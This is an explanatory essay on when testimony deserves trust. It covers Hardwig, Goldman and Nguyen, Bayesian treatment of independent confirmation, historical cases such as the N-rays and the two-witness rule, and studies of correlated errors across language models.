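# Trusting sources whose claims cannot be independently checked, including AI systems

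## When is a claim beyond a listener's power to check?

People learn most of what they know about history, medicine, distant places and one another from what others tell them. Philosophers call a statement that someone offers to others as true *testimony*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* follows a broad usage, in which testimony happens whenever one person tells another something. The modern debate about when such statements deserve belief goes back to David Hume and Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. The debate now extends to a new kind of source, AI systems whose answers their users often cannot check.

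Suppose a patient notices that her heart skips beats. A cardiologist records a trace of her heartbeat and tells her that these are premature ventricular contractions, extra beats that are harmless in her case. She has seen the trace but cannot read it, and she believes him. This is *epistemic trust*, believing something because a source says it, without having checked it. Astola and Alfano (2024), in *Social Epistemology*, describe this from the speaker's side, as asking others to take one's word. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, listed the diagnosis of his own irregular heartbeat among the things he believed without having the evidence, along with the link between smoking and lung cancer and the state of his carburetor.

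### Why a listener cannot check

A claim that one person cannot check may be easy for another to check, or for the same person ten years later. So for each obstacle, it helps to ask whether anyone else could check the claim.

The patient lacks the skill to read the trace, though a second cardiologist has it. Hardwig quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch, who argue that a layperson let loose in an observatory would not know how to use the instruments, and that if she did get a result that contradicted the astronomers, she could rightly assume she had made a mistake. She would therefore learn little even from a test she carried out herself. Training does not always remove the obstacle, either. Hardwig reports that he struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus, and he doubts that he could ever possess the evidence for relativity.

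Other claims would take too much money and work to check. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, from a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps another 50. The teams then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Another large collaboration could in principle repeat the work. But William Bugg, one of the authors, expected a different group to have a better technique within three years, which would leave little reason to repeat it.

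Suppose the cardiologist adds that the patient will be in good health in ten years. Almost anyone will be able to check that in ten years, but the patient has to decide about treatment now, when even the cardiologist can't check it. Enough time has passed to check his older forecasts, though, and someone may have recorded how many were right.

When a patient says that her chest hurts, the doctor has to trust her. Her pain is *private knowledge*, meaning knowledge that a source cannot show to others. The doctor can see whether her behaviour fits the report but cannot examine the pain. People may still be excellent sources on such matters. Nick Leonard, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2021), remarks that our friends are probably very reliable about the music they like, and that some of them are much less reliable about politics. Reports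 of religious experience also rest on private knowledge, but they make far larger claims.

In cases of *withheld knowledge*, the source could show its evidence but chooses not to. A drug company may keep its trial data private, and a government may refuse to say how it learned of a plot. People with access to the evidence can check such claims, and a court or an inspector can sometimes gain access. Ordinary listeners have to rely on those who can check or on the source itself.

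Moral advice raises another difficulty. Suppose a friend tells the patient that she owes it to her children to tell them about her condition. Nothing about this advice is secret or technical, and the friend can explain all her reasons, but there is no test whose result both sides would accept. Other people can criticise the friend's argument, but they cannot check her conclusion the way a second cardiologist can check a trace. Leonard notes that one can clearly learn from a friend that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that one can learn from her word alone that eating its meat is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divide writers on the question into pessimists, who find something wrong with relying on others in moral matters, and optimists, who think moral testimony is no worse than the ordinary sort.

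### Relying on evidence that one does not have

Hardwig argues that a patient can rationally believe her doctor's diagnosis even if she has no evidence for it and could not follow his evidence if he showed it to her. In his view, her belief is rational because she has good reasons to believe that the doctor has good reasons for the diagnosis. She knows something of his training, and she knows that he carried out the examination. Hardwig supports this by noting that people in a complex society collectively know far more that bears on any one person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If rational belief required having the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

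Hardwig also thinks that a layperson who insists on judging for herself usually does worse. She can master one subject if she has the talent, but if she tried to master them all, she would end up with beliefs that he calls "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". Asking other doctors about the cardiologist is sensible, but she then has to rely on their judgment instead. Hardwig does allow her to refuse to defer when she has reason to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for her than for the expert's peers, who can test his arguments directly and will find him out. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig concedes that she must either suspend belief or settle the matter on grounds that are not rational.

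One doubtful step in Hardwig's argument is his claim that B's reasons are not evidence for *p* at all. He argues that the case for *p* is no stronger after B discovers that A has evidence than it was before. That is true of the evidence that exists in the world, but much less obviously true of the evidence B has, since before the appointment she did not know that a competent person had found her heartbeat harmless. Hardwig grants in a footnote that the issue is delicate, and says that most of his argument still holds as long as B's reasons depend on A's.

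The argument has a limit that matters more for uncheckable claims. Hardwig says every chain of reliance has to end with someone who has the evidence. In medicine or physics, a whole community is close to the evidence, and its members can vouch for or expose one another. With a pain or a well-kept secret, the speaker may be the only person who has the evidence, which leaves the listener no one else to ask.

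To trust A, B needs reason to think that A is competent, meaning in a position to know whether *p*, and sincere, meaning that he says what he believes. Malcolm (2018), in *How to Insult and Compliment a Testifier*, similarly notes that a listener who disbelieves a speaker can slight her by judging her incompetent as a knower or insincere as a teller. A doctor can be honest but out of date, or brilliant but own shares in the company that makes the pacemaker she recommends, and her diploma is no evidence about her motives. Which of the two is in doubt depends on the claim. Few people would question a patient's competence about her own pain, though an insurer may well question her sincerity. With a ten-year forecast, competence is the greater worry.

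A case that Leonard takes from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey complicates the demand for sincerity. Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, has read the textbooks on evolution and tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe it, but her pupils still seem to learn a fact from her. If so, a listener needs a source whose statements vary with the truth, and a competent speaker's statements usually do so because the speaker is sincere.

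### Three accounts of why testimony justifies belief

Hume traced people's confidence in reports to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", meaning they have found that what witnesses say usually agrees with the facts. His successors, the reductionists, require a listener to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker reliable, and these reasons must not rest on testimony. They fear that dropping this requirement would permit gullibility, since a reader could then justifiably believe a random blogger merely for lack of any reason to doubt him. Some reductionists ask for proof that testimony *in general* is reliable, which is hard to get without relying on more testimony, since checking Alice's word may take Bill's, and checking Bill's may take Carly's. Local reductionism is stronger because it asks only whether this speaker is reliable on this subject, on this occasion. A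 listener who has visited a friend and seen the puppies the friend had described has enough reason to believe the friend's next report of a new pet.

Critics reply with the example of a traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel. She knows almost nothing about him, yet she seems entitled to believe him. Reductionists answer that she knows more than the critics allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), an earlier entry under the same title, lists the evidence available to any competent speaker of a language: most testimony is true, lying is usually more trouble than honesty, liars risk their reputations, and listeners filter out wildly implausible claims. This answer works for directions to a hotel, largely because people act on what they hear and notice when it is wrong, as the traveller would if she found no hotel. The general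 record of testimony supports claims that no one ever tests more weakly, because errors in them go unnoticed.

Non-reductionists think a listener may believe what she hears by default, as she believes her eyes, and needs reasons only for doubting it. Reid observed that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is strongest in small children and experience then restrains it. C. A. J. Coady added that hardly anyone has the time or means to confirm enough of history, medicine or biology to establish that testimony on these subjects is reliable. Tyler Burge, who calls lying for fun "a form of craziness", argues that we are entitled to accept what a speaker intelligibly presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to.

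Lackey objects to default trust with an example in which aliens drop a diary that appears to be in English and to record that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the diary, but also no reason to think that aliens write English, mean it literally or tell the truth, so believing it seems foolish. Some non-reductionists deny that it is foolish. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson give a better reply, that default trust can include a duty to stay alert for signs that a speaker is unreliable. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that once reductionists and non-reductionists both require the listener to monitor the speaker, their disagreement may be largely about a label. When the speaker is an expert or is reporting a secret, the listener can still watch for hesitation or an obvious motive, but she is in no position to recognise a false claim,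 which would be the most telling sign of unreliability.

A third group, the defenders of the assurance view, focus on what the speaker does. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argued that someone who tells another person that *p* openly takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it from ordinary evidence. Peter Graham's review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (2020), illustrates the difference with an example. A guest who sees his host walk purposefully to the fridge has evidence that there is beer in it. If the host tells him there is beer, the host has vouched for it, and the guest has a right to complain if there is none.

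Lackey objects to this with the case of an eavesdropper. Evelyn overhears a friend tell you that the ice cream shop is open. The friend has not assured her of anything, but her belief seems as good as yours, which suggests that the assurance gives you no extra reason for belief. Moran's answer, as Graham reconstructs it, is that only the addressee gains the right to complain, but anyone who knows of that right can use it as a reason to believe the claim. Similarly, drivers expect others to keep roughly to the speed limit because the police can fine speeders, even though drivers cannot fine each other.

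The answer resolves the Evelyn case. It also makes assurance look much more like evidence, since both listeners now rely on the likelihood that an accountable speaker has taken care. Moran accepts that an assurance gives a *good* reason only if the speaker is sincere and has looked into the matter properly. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, uses this against Moran's comparison of assurance with promising, because a careless assurance gives the listener no good reason to believe, whereas a promise binds even a careless promiser. Uncheckable claims raise a further difficulty, because a right to complain restrains a speaker only so far as someone might discover that he was wrong, and where discovery is impossible he can accept responsibility at no risk.

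### How much a statement should change a belief

Probability theory offers a way to put a size on all this. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, is:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If three in four patients with these symptoms have a harmless condition, the odds that this patient's condition is harmless are 3 to 1 before the cardiologist speaks. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is the cardiologist's statement "it is harmless". Suppose he says this to 90% of patients whose condition is harmless and to 10% of those whose condition is not. The likelihood ratio is then 90 divided by 10, or 9. Multiplying the initial odds by 9 gives 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

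Suppose he tells every patient the same thing. He is as likely to say it when it is false as when it is true, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. He may be reassuring everyone because he cannot read a trace, or because he can but dislikes giving bad news. Either way, the patient learns nothing from the statement, so she needs him to be both competent and sincere. The starting odds matter too. A ratio of 9 raises odds of 1 to 1,000 only to 9 to 1,000, so the claim is still very probably false.

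The rule does not settle the dispute between the three accounts, because it takes the likelihood ratio as given. Reductionists want the listener to have evidence for the ratio, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alvin Goldman, among others, for a Bayesian analysis of how she can get it. A non-reductionist can let her start with a ratio well above 1 and lower it when something looks wrong. For a cardiologist, a hospital could estimate both percentages by following his patients for some years. Without such data, the 10% is the harder figure to replace. It is the rate at which the source makes the claim when the claim is false, and if nobody can tell that it is false, the figure has to come from the source's record on other questions, what is known of its motives, or a guess.

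## What does independent confirmation add to a source's word?

A listener who doubts one source will usually ask another, but how much this helps depends on where the second source got its information. *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) illustrates this with a murder inquiry. One witness says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, a second that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. These reports fit together well, but their fit is weak evidence if the witnesses had a chance to concoct the story together, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

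On this account, sources are independent if they observe the facts they report on and neither the other reports nor other facts influence what they say. In terms of probability, given whether a claim is true, learning what one source said does not change the probability of what another will say. Two accurate sources will still agree most of the time, because both respond to the truth, but an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely.

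A second report confirms a claim only if the report could have been different had the claim been false, and only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first source's. A doctor who gives every patient the same diagnosis can't confirm a colleague's diagnosis, and neither can one who copies it. Even two doctors who have never met can make the same error if they both read traces from the same faulty machine.

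### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that she has a condition found in only 1% of people with her symptoms. He is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition, so his diagnosis has a likelihood ratio of 9, as in the earlier example. Before his diagnosis, the odds that she has it are 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, his diagnosis multiplies those odds by 9, and so does each further independent report of the same quality.

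| Reports that she has the condition | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| Two, independent | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| Three, independent | 729 to 99 | 88% |
| Two, where the second doctor copies the first 60% of the time | 13.5 to 99 | 12% |

The last row describes a second cardiologist who is often too busy to read the trace and signs whatever her colleague wrote in 60% of cases. If the patient has the condition, she will confirm his correct diagnosis 96% of the time (the 60% she copies, plus 90% of the remaining 40%). If the patient does not have it, she will confirm his mistake 64% of the time (the same 60%, plus 10% of the remaining 40%). Dividing 96 by 64 gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. Between five and six such colleagues, each copying him in the same way, would add as much as one who always reads the trace.

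Her disagreement is much stronger evidence than her agreement. She can contradict him only when she has read the trace herself, so her contradiction counts as much as an independent report. It divides the odds by 9, which cancels the effect of his diagnosis and returns the patient's chance of having the condition to 1%.

One more accurate source can also provide stronger evidence than two less accurate ones. If a cardiologist wrongly diagnosed the condition in 1% of healthy patients instead of 10%, his ratio would be 90, compared with a combined 81 for two independent cardiologists who each have the 10% rate.

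### Experiments before witnesses

The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, tried to make experimental results open to people other than the experimenter. Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985) describes its methods, using as its main example Robert Boyle's pump, which drew the air out of a glass globe. Fellows of the Society watched experiments together, and some signed a register as witnesses. Boyle wrote long accounts, with engravings of the apparatus and descriptions of failed trials, so that readers could picture the scene almost as if they had attended. Shapin and Schaffer call this "virtual witnessing". Boyle also hoped that others would build pumps and repeat his work.

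A roomful of witnesses is a good safeguard against an experimenter who lies or misreads his instruments, but not against a leaking pump, because the leak misleads everyone in the room. Only a different pump in different hands could expose that error, and pumps were expensive and hard to build. Shapin and Schaffer found no case from those years of anyone getting one to work from Boyle's text alone. Boyle's philosophical opponent Thomas Hobbes also complained that the meetings were not truly public, since the Society chose who came in. The details in Boyle's reports gave absent readers reason to think him careful, but they had only his word for those details, and a dishonest author could have invented even the failed trials.

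### The N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, an eminent physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. Hines, in *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?*, reports that other scientists published at least 30 papers confirming it within a year. The Spectator (1907) put the number of original papers between 1903 and 1906 at 176. The experimenters mostly detected the rays by sitting in a dark room and judging by eye whether a faint spark or a line of phosphorescent paint had become brighter. Many skilled physicists elsewhere tried the same experiments and saw nothing.

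The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and described his findings in a letter to *Nature*, which Hines reprints. In one experiment, Wood's hand was supposed to dim a spark by blocking the rays. He asked the observers to call out when he moved it, and they were never right. In another, an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and an observer located its bright bands with the phosphorescent line. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the observer kept finding the bands in the same places. A steel file supposedly made a dim clock face clearer, and an observer reported the same effect when Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood.

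Wood also asked the experimenter and his assistant to tell from the screen whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or to the right. They got it wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. Three trials are enough to matter here, because missing all three is 125 times more probable for an observer who is guessing than for one who can see the rays and is right 90% of the time. The probabilities are one in eight and one in a thousand.

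The observer gave the same report with the prism as without it, so the report had a likelihood ratio of 1, and even 176 such papers would leave the odds unchanged. The scientists could confirm the claim without copying from one another because they shared a method that let an observer see what he expected to see.

Blondlot's side offered photographs as objective proof, but Wood noticed that the experimenter shifted the plate by hand every five seconds, knowing which image he was exposing, and so could have favoured one without meaning to. To prevent this, Wood proposed using two sealed screens that looked alike, one containing wet paper, which was supposed to stop N-rays, and the other dry paper, which was not. One person would choose the screen and keep a record, while another exposed the plates without knowing which screen was in place. Any difference between the photographs would then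 have to come from the rays.

Hines cites the historian M. J. Nye, who found that the French Academy of Sciences received only one more confirmation of N-rays in the following years. Wood's letter rested on his word alone, since nobody else in the room had noticed his tricks. It persuaded people partly because other laboratories had already failed to find the rays and any physicist with the equipment could try the same tricks in a day.

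### One witness, no witness

Boyle defended his reliance on several witnesses by pointing to murder trials, where one witness was not enough to convict but two usually were. The rule's Latin name is *unus testis, nullus testis*, "one witness, no witness". Deuteronomy requires two or three witnesses. In 334 the emperor Constantine ordered judges not to hear a lone witness, however high his rank, and Prussian and Austrian courts still applied a version of the rule in the eighteenth century. Dutch law still forbids a criminal conviction on one witness's statement alone, and Scots law generally requires two independent sources of evidence.

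The two-witness rule protects an accused person from being ruined by a single witness, who may have misperceived, forgotten or lied. Probability gives the rule some support, since an unlikely accusation can remain unlikely after one ordinary report. But counting witnesses is a crude way to measure evidence. Two friends who had agreed on a story would satisfy the rule, while one excellent witness would not, even if her word deserved more weight than that of two ordinary strangers. The Scots requirement is better here because it requires independent evidence and doesn't insist on a second eyewitness.

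Critics object most to the corroboration rule's effect in rape cases, where often only the victim and the perpetrator were present. A true complaint then fails however credible the complainant is, and an offender is protected simply by acting in private. For this reason, the rules of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated that a victim's testimony of sexual assault needed no corroboration.

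The legal scholar Andreas Wacke argues that judicial torture long hid a drawback of the rule. A court that had only one witness could torture the accused until he confessed. After Prussia abolished torture in 1740 and Austria in 1776, courts had to acquit people they strongly suspected. Many jurisdictions found this intolerable and dropped the rule.

The critics are right that the lack of a second witness is no evidence against a complaint if nobody else could have seen the act. It would be evidence if the complainant said the assault took place in a crowded square. Dropping the rule leaves the court to judge how reliable a single witness is, but does not make her any more reliable.

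### Is a second AI model a second witness?

*Language models* are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and answer in text. A user who doubts one model's answer can put the same question to another company's model within seconds. The two models answer separately, but their developers may have trained them on much of the same text and in similar ways, so they may have learned the same mistakes.

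In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public ranking of models run at Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a ranking on the website HuggingFace. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On HuggingFace, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

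Random choice is too low a standard, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would fall for them too. To allow for this, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and compared each pair's matching errors with the number expected from the wrong answers of the other 36. On average, pairs still matched more often than expected. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing shared the least structure, measured by how well a compression program could shrink their texts together.

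Different models also make the same mistakes when they have no list of options to choose from. Programmers who ask for code sometimes get references to software modules that do not exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) reports that 55% of the invented modules it covers, all for the programming language Rust, appeared in more than one model's output. Two models are unlikely to invent the same name by chance, so their errors are probably related, and a second model's use of a module does not prove that it exists.

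*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better of two responses in 400 cases with a reference answer. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. At 92% accuracy, one model's verdict multiplies the odds that its chosen response is better by 11.5 (92 divided by 8). Because the errors are correlated, a second model's agreement multiplies those odds by only about another 1.6, close to the 1.5 for the cardiologist who copies 60% of her diagnoses.

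To express what a whole panel is worth, Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of judges and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between their errors. Together, the three leading models provide as much independent information as about 1.4 independent judges. At the same correlation, a hundred models would provide as much as fewer than 1.8. The researchers warn that this figure does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

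Mistakes in the reference answers could make these correlations look too high. If the reference is wrong in 3 cases out of 100, good judges will all seem to err in those cases, so judges who seem to err in only 8 cases out of 100 would share 3 of those errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the reference answers barely changed their result, but they tested this on ten weaker judges, who erred more than a third of the time. The same doubt applies to Chen's (2026) finding, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, that all 67 models in one test failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That was about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between models would predict, though 17 is a small number to draw conclusions from.

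A second opinion from a different company's model may not help much. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, among smaller models, an auditor from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it checked than an auditor from the same family did. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models were only weakly correlated with those of small, freely downloadable ones (0.07), but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A panel that mixed the two kinds contained more independent information than the three leading models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate.

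A majority vote can even do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voted on legal questions and got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for using agreement between models to select answers, but its mathematical model includes a "shared-error floor", the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer. These errors produce no disagreement, so comparing the models' answers can't reveal them.

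A second model seems more useful for finding faults than for approving work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 items written by one model, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The evidence is weak. Song could not verify some of the records, and two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about as well as the mixed pair, so the different model may just have been a better reviewer. Still, a user can look at a particular error that a reviewer points out, but has to take a reviewer's approval on trust.

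### Confirmation that readers take on trust

Most people who believe a confirmed finding rely on someone else's confirmation. In a 1904 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, the writer called the N-ray extraordinary but saw "little room" for reasonable doubt, given the published experiments of "such distinguished physicists" as Blondlot and his colleague Augustin Charpentier. The writer was deferring to experts who had examined the evidence, as Hardwig recommends. He had no way of knowing that the experts shared a method that would have shown them the rays whether or not the rays existed.

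A reader who relies on confirmation by others has to believe that several people tested the claim, that their tests could have failed, and that they would have reported a failure. If ten laboratories test a false claim and each has a 10% chance of wrongly confirming it, on average one will confirm it. If the others don't report their failures, a reader will hear only about the confirmation and think the claim has been confirmed.

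Confirmation by others still makes deception and error less likely, because several people would have to go wrong in the same direction without a rival exposing them. But the reader usually has to take their independence on trust too. The patient with the rare condition sees two signatures under her diagnosis but cannot tell from them whether the second cardiologist always reads the trace or usually copies the first cardiologist's conclusion. The diagnosis has a 45% chance of being correct in the first case and a 12% chance in the second.

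## How can a layperson judge whether an expert deserves trust?

Suppose the patient's two cardiologists disagree about whether to operate. She may be entitled by default to believe what people tell her, as Burge holds, but she can't believe both doctors. She needs a reason to prefer one, and she has to find it without learning cardiology. Plato raised an early version of this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

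Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gave the problem its modern form. He defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject, far better than most people's, and can use it to answer new questions. A novice has no opinions on the subject, or none she trusts enough to judge the experts by. If two cardiologists disagree about a case, a third could compare their reasoning with his own view of it, but the patient has no view to compare it with.

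Much of what an expert says is *esoteric*, meaning that it belongs to the expert's field and a novice cannot tell whether it is true. *Exoteric* statements lie outside the field, and a novice may be able to check them. If a doctor tells a patient "this trace shows a dangerous rhythm", that is esoteric, while "I have performed this operation 400 times" is exoteric, since the hospital's records could confirm it. The claim that the evidence supports the conclusion is usually esoteric too, so the patient could understand every word of the doctor's argument and still not know whether it was sound.

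### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman argues that a novice can sometimes have good grounds for thinking that one of two experts has better reasons than the other. He is replying to Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

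The patient could listen to the two doctors argue. She can't assess their medical claims, but she may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman calls this "dialectical superiority" and thinks the best explanation may be that the first doctor knows more. He admits the sign is delicate, because a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, adds that a good coach would teach an expert to reply confidently even to objections he can't answer, and a listener who can't follow the content would never notice.

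She could also count how many other cardiologists side with each doctor. As with the copied diagnoses, some of those opinions may add no evidence. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, and notes that they need not be fully obedient. If a follower adopts 80% of the guru's opinions, and does so as often when the guru is wrong as when he is right, the follower's agreement still has a likelihood ratio of 1. A second expert's agreement does add evidence if he searched the first expert's reasons for flaws and would have objected had he found any. For this reason, Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary biologists. He allows that near-unanimity among experts may be worth following, but a modest majority is weak evidence unless the novice knows how its members reached their opinions.

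Degrees, licences and awards record what other experts thought of a person's competence. Examiners tend to pass candidates who have learned what the examiners themselves believe, so a credential can be no more reliable than the field that grants it. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many credentials. A novice may also misread a credential. Guerrero mentions sham institutions, professions that rate nearly all their members "excellent", and industries that have founded their own "peer-reviewed" journals.

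Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. Companies may mainly sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising, which could explain part of the gap. To the extent that the gap comes from bias, a company's favourable study is weak evidence, because the company would probably have published one even if the drug were poor. Often, though, both sides have something to gain. The surgeon earns money from operations, and his rival may work for a clinic that loses patients to surgeons. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funds may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and then their agreement and credentials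 will mislead.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence.

### How an esoteric claim becomes checkable

Goldman argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's track record, even though a patient would seem to need medical knowledge to find out how often a cardiologist has been right. Whether a statement is esoteric, meaning that only experts can assess it, depends on a person's position, which can change. His example is a solar eclipse predicted for Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, only someone with an astronomer's training could say whether the prediction was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to see for themselves.

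A driver doesn't know beforehand whether a new fuel pump will make her car start, but after the repair she can turn the key and find out. If the mechanic is repeatedly right about things she could not have known in advance, she can conclude that he has some special knowledge, even though she still cannot say what it consists of.

A success is stronger evidence of expertise when a guesser would be less likely to match it. Someone tossing a coin will get half of all yes-or-no questions right, so even an infallible expert is only twice as likely as a guesser to answer one correctly, a likelihood ratio of 2. Goldman points out that many questions have far more possible answers. A doctor prescribing a drug, for example, chooses among tens of thousands. If a good doctor picks an effective drug half the time, and a guesser would do so once in 10,000 tries, a single success has a likelihood ratio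 of 5,000. Real guessers would do better, since they would rule out most of the drugs, but the ratio would still be large.

A verified record can also support trust in other people. If a surgeon's results are excellent, the doctors she has trained probably share some of her skill, and her opinion of a colleague deserves weight. A novice who has verified a few experts can therefore find grounds for trusting many more. Credentials and agreement among experts also become more useful, because the novice now has reason to trust the people who grant the credentials or who agree.

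Yet a visible success may confirm less than it seems to. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, observes that new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if the patient has the operation and feels well a year later, she has some evidence that the surgeon operates competently, but she can't tell whether she would have been just as well without the operation. To find that out, someone would have to compare many similar patients who did and did not have it. Often nobody has collected such figures, and a juror who hears two expert witnesses has no chance to look for them.

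### Fields that outsiders cannot test

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what happens in a field where novices can't recognise any successes. He calls a field "obvious" if an average adult can recognise its successes, as in axe-throwing, where she can see whether the axe hits the target. In a "subtle" field, only experts can tell good work from bad. Nguyen says he can't distinguish a good number theory proof from mechanically generated garbage, for instance.

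Particle physics is subtle too, but it is linked to nuclear engineering, which is not. Nuclear engineers rely on the results of particle physicists, and anyone can tell whether a reactor produces power or explodes. A layperson can trust the engineers because their reactors work, and trust the physicists because the engineers depend on them. She also has some reason to accept the physicists' own rankings of one another. A working reactor is good evidence for the physics used in its design, but it offers only indirect support for a particle that no engineer has any use for, by suggesting that physicists as a group have sound standards.

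A *cognitive island* is a field that has no test whose results a layperson can judge and no link to a field that has one. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples, though he does not try to prove it. The friend who told the patient that she owes it to her children to tell them about her condition was giving moral advice. If the patient has poor moral judgment, she will not recognize good advice, and no obvious failure will show her that the friend is wrong. Morality may not be completely isolated, since moral advice often includes ordinary predictions. The friend might say that the children will resent the secret if they discover it later, and the patient could ask families who have kept a similar secret. Their answers would test how well the friend understands children, but not whether the patient has a duty to tell them.

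The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts are of no use, because people who lack moral expertise cannot recognise an expert and people who have it do not need one. Nguyen replies that expertise comes in degrees, and that people with some expertise can still benefit from others' help. He describes a friend who always reaches the same moral conclusions as he does, but in moments rather than a month. If he must decide at once whether to report a student for plagiarism, he can sensibly follow her judgment. He might also know that he tends to misjudge racial jokes, and so consult someone whose judgment he has found sound on other matters. An adviser whose arguments regularly change his mind is probably a better judge than he is.

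But in each of these cases, he relies on his own moral judgment to choose the adviser. If that judgment is bad, he will choose a bad adviser, who will strengthen his mistakes. Nguyen gives the example of a racist who picks a more fanatical racist as his guide, and calls the result a "runaway echo chamber". He stresses that it doesn't require laziness or bad faith. A person can consult others, listen to their reasons and revise his views, and still go further wrong with every step. Experts also can't settle a public moral dispute, because the two sides will disagree about who the experts are.

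A layperson could instead stop choosing advisers and listen to everyone equally. Nguyen discusses computer simulations in which Bert Baumgaertner tried this. The simulated agents reached more true beliefs only if the confident ones also tended to be right. Without that assumption, the most entrenched beliefs spread, whether or not they were true.

### Does using the tests take expertise?

Levy argues that novices are in a similar position in ordinary science. He accepts that people use tests like Goldman's and that the tests often help, but he denies that a novice who does not already know whom to trust in a lasting dispute can use them to find out.

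Levy's main example is climate change. Many people who deny that humans are causing it accept that most climate scientists disagree with them, but they blame this on groupthink. To judge whether they are right, a novice would have to know how much scientists *should* rely on one another. All scientists do so to some extent. A biologist, for example, accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and drops whole lines of research because her colleagues have abandoned them. The right amount of deference differs from field to field, and Levy argues that only people with detailed knowledge of a field can recognise it.

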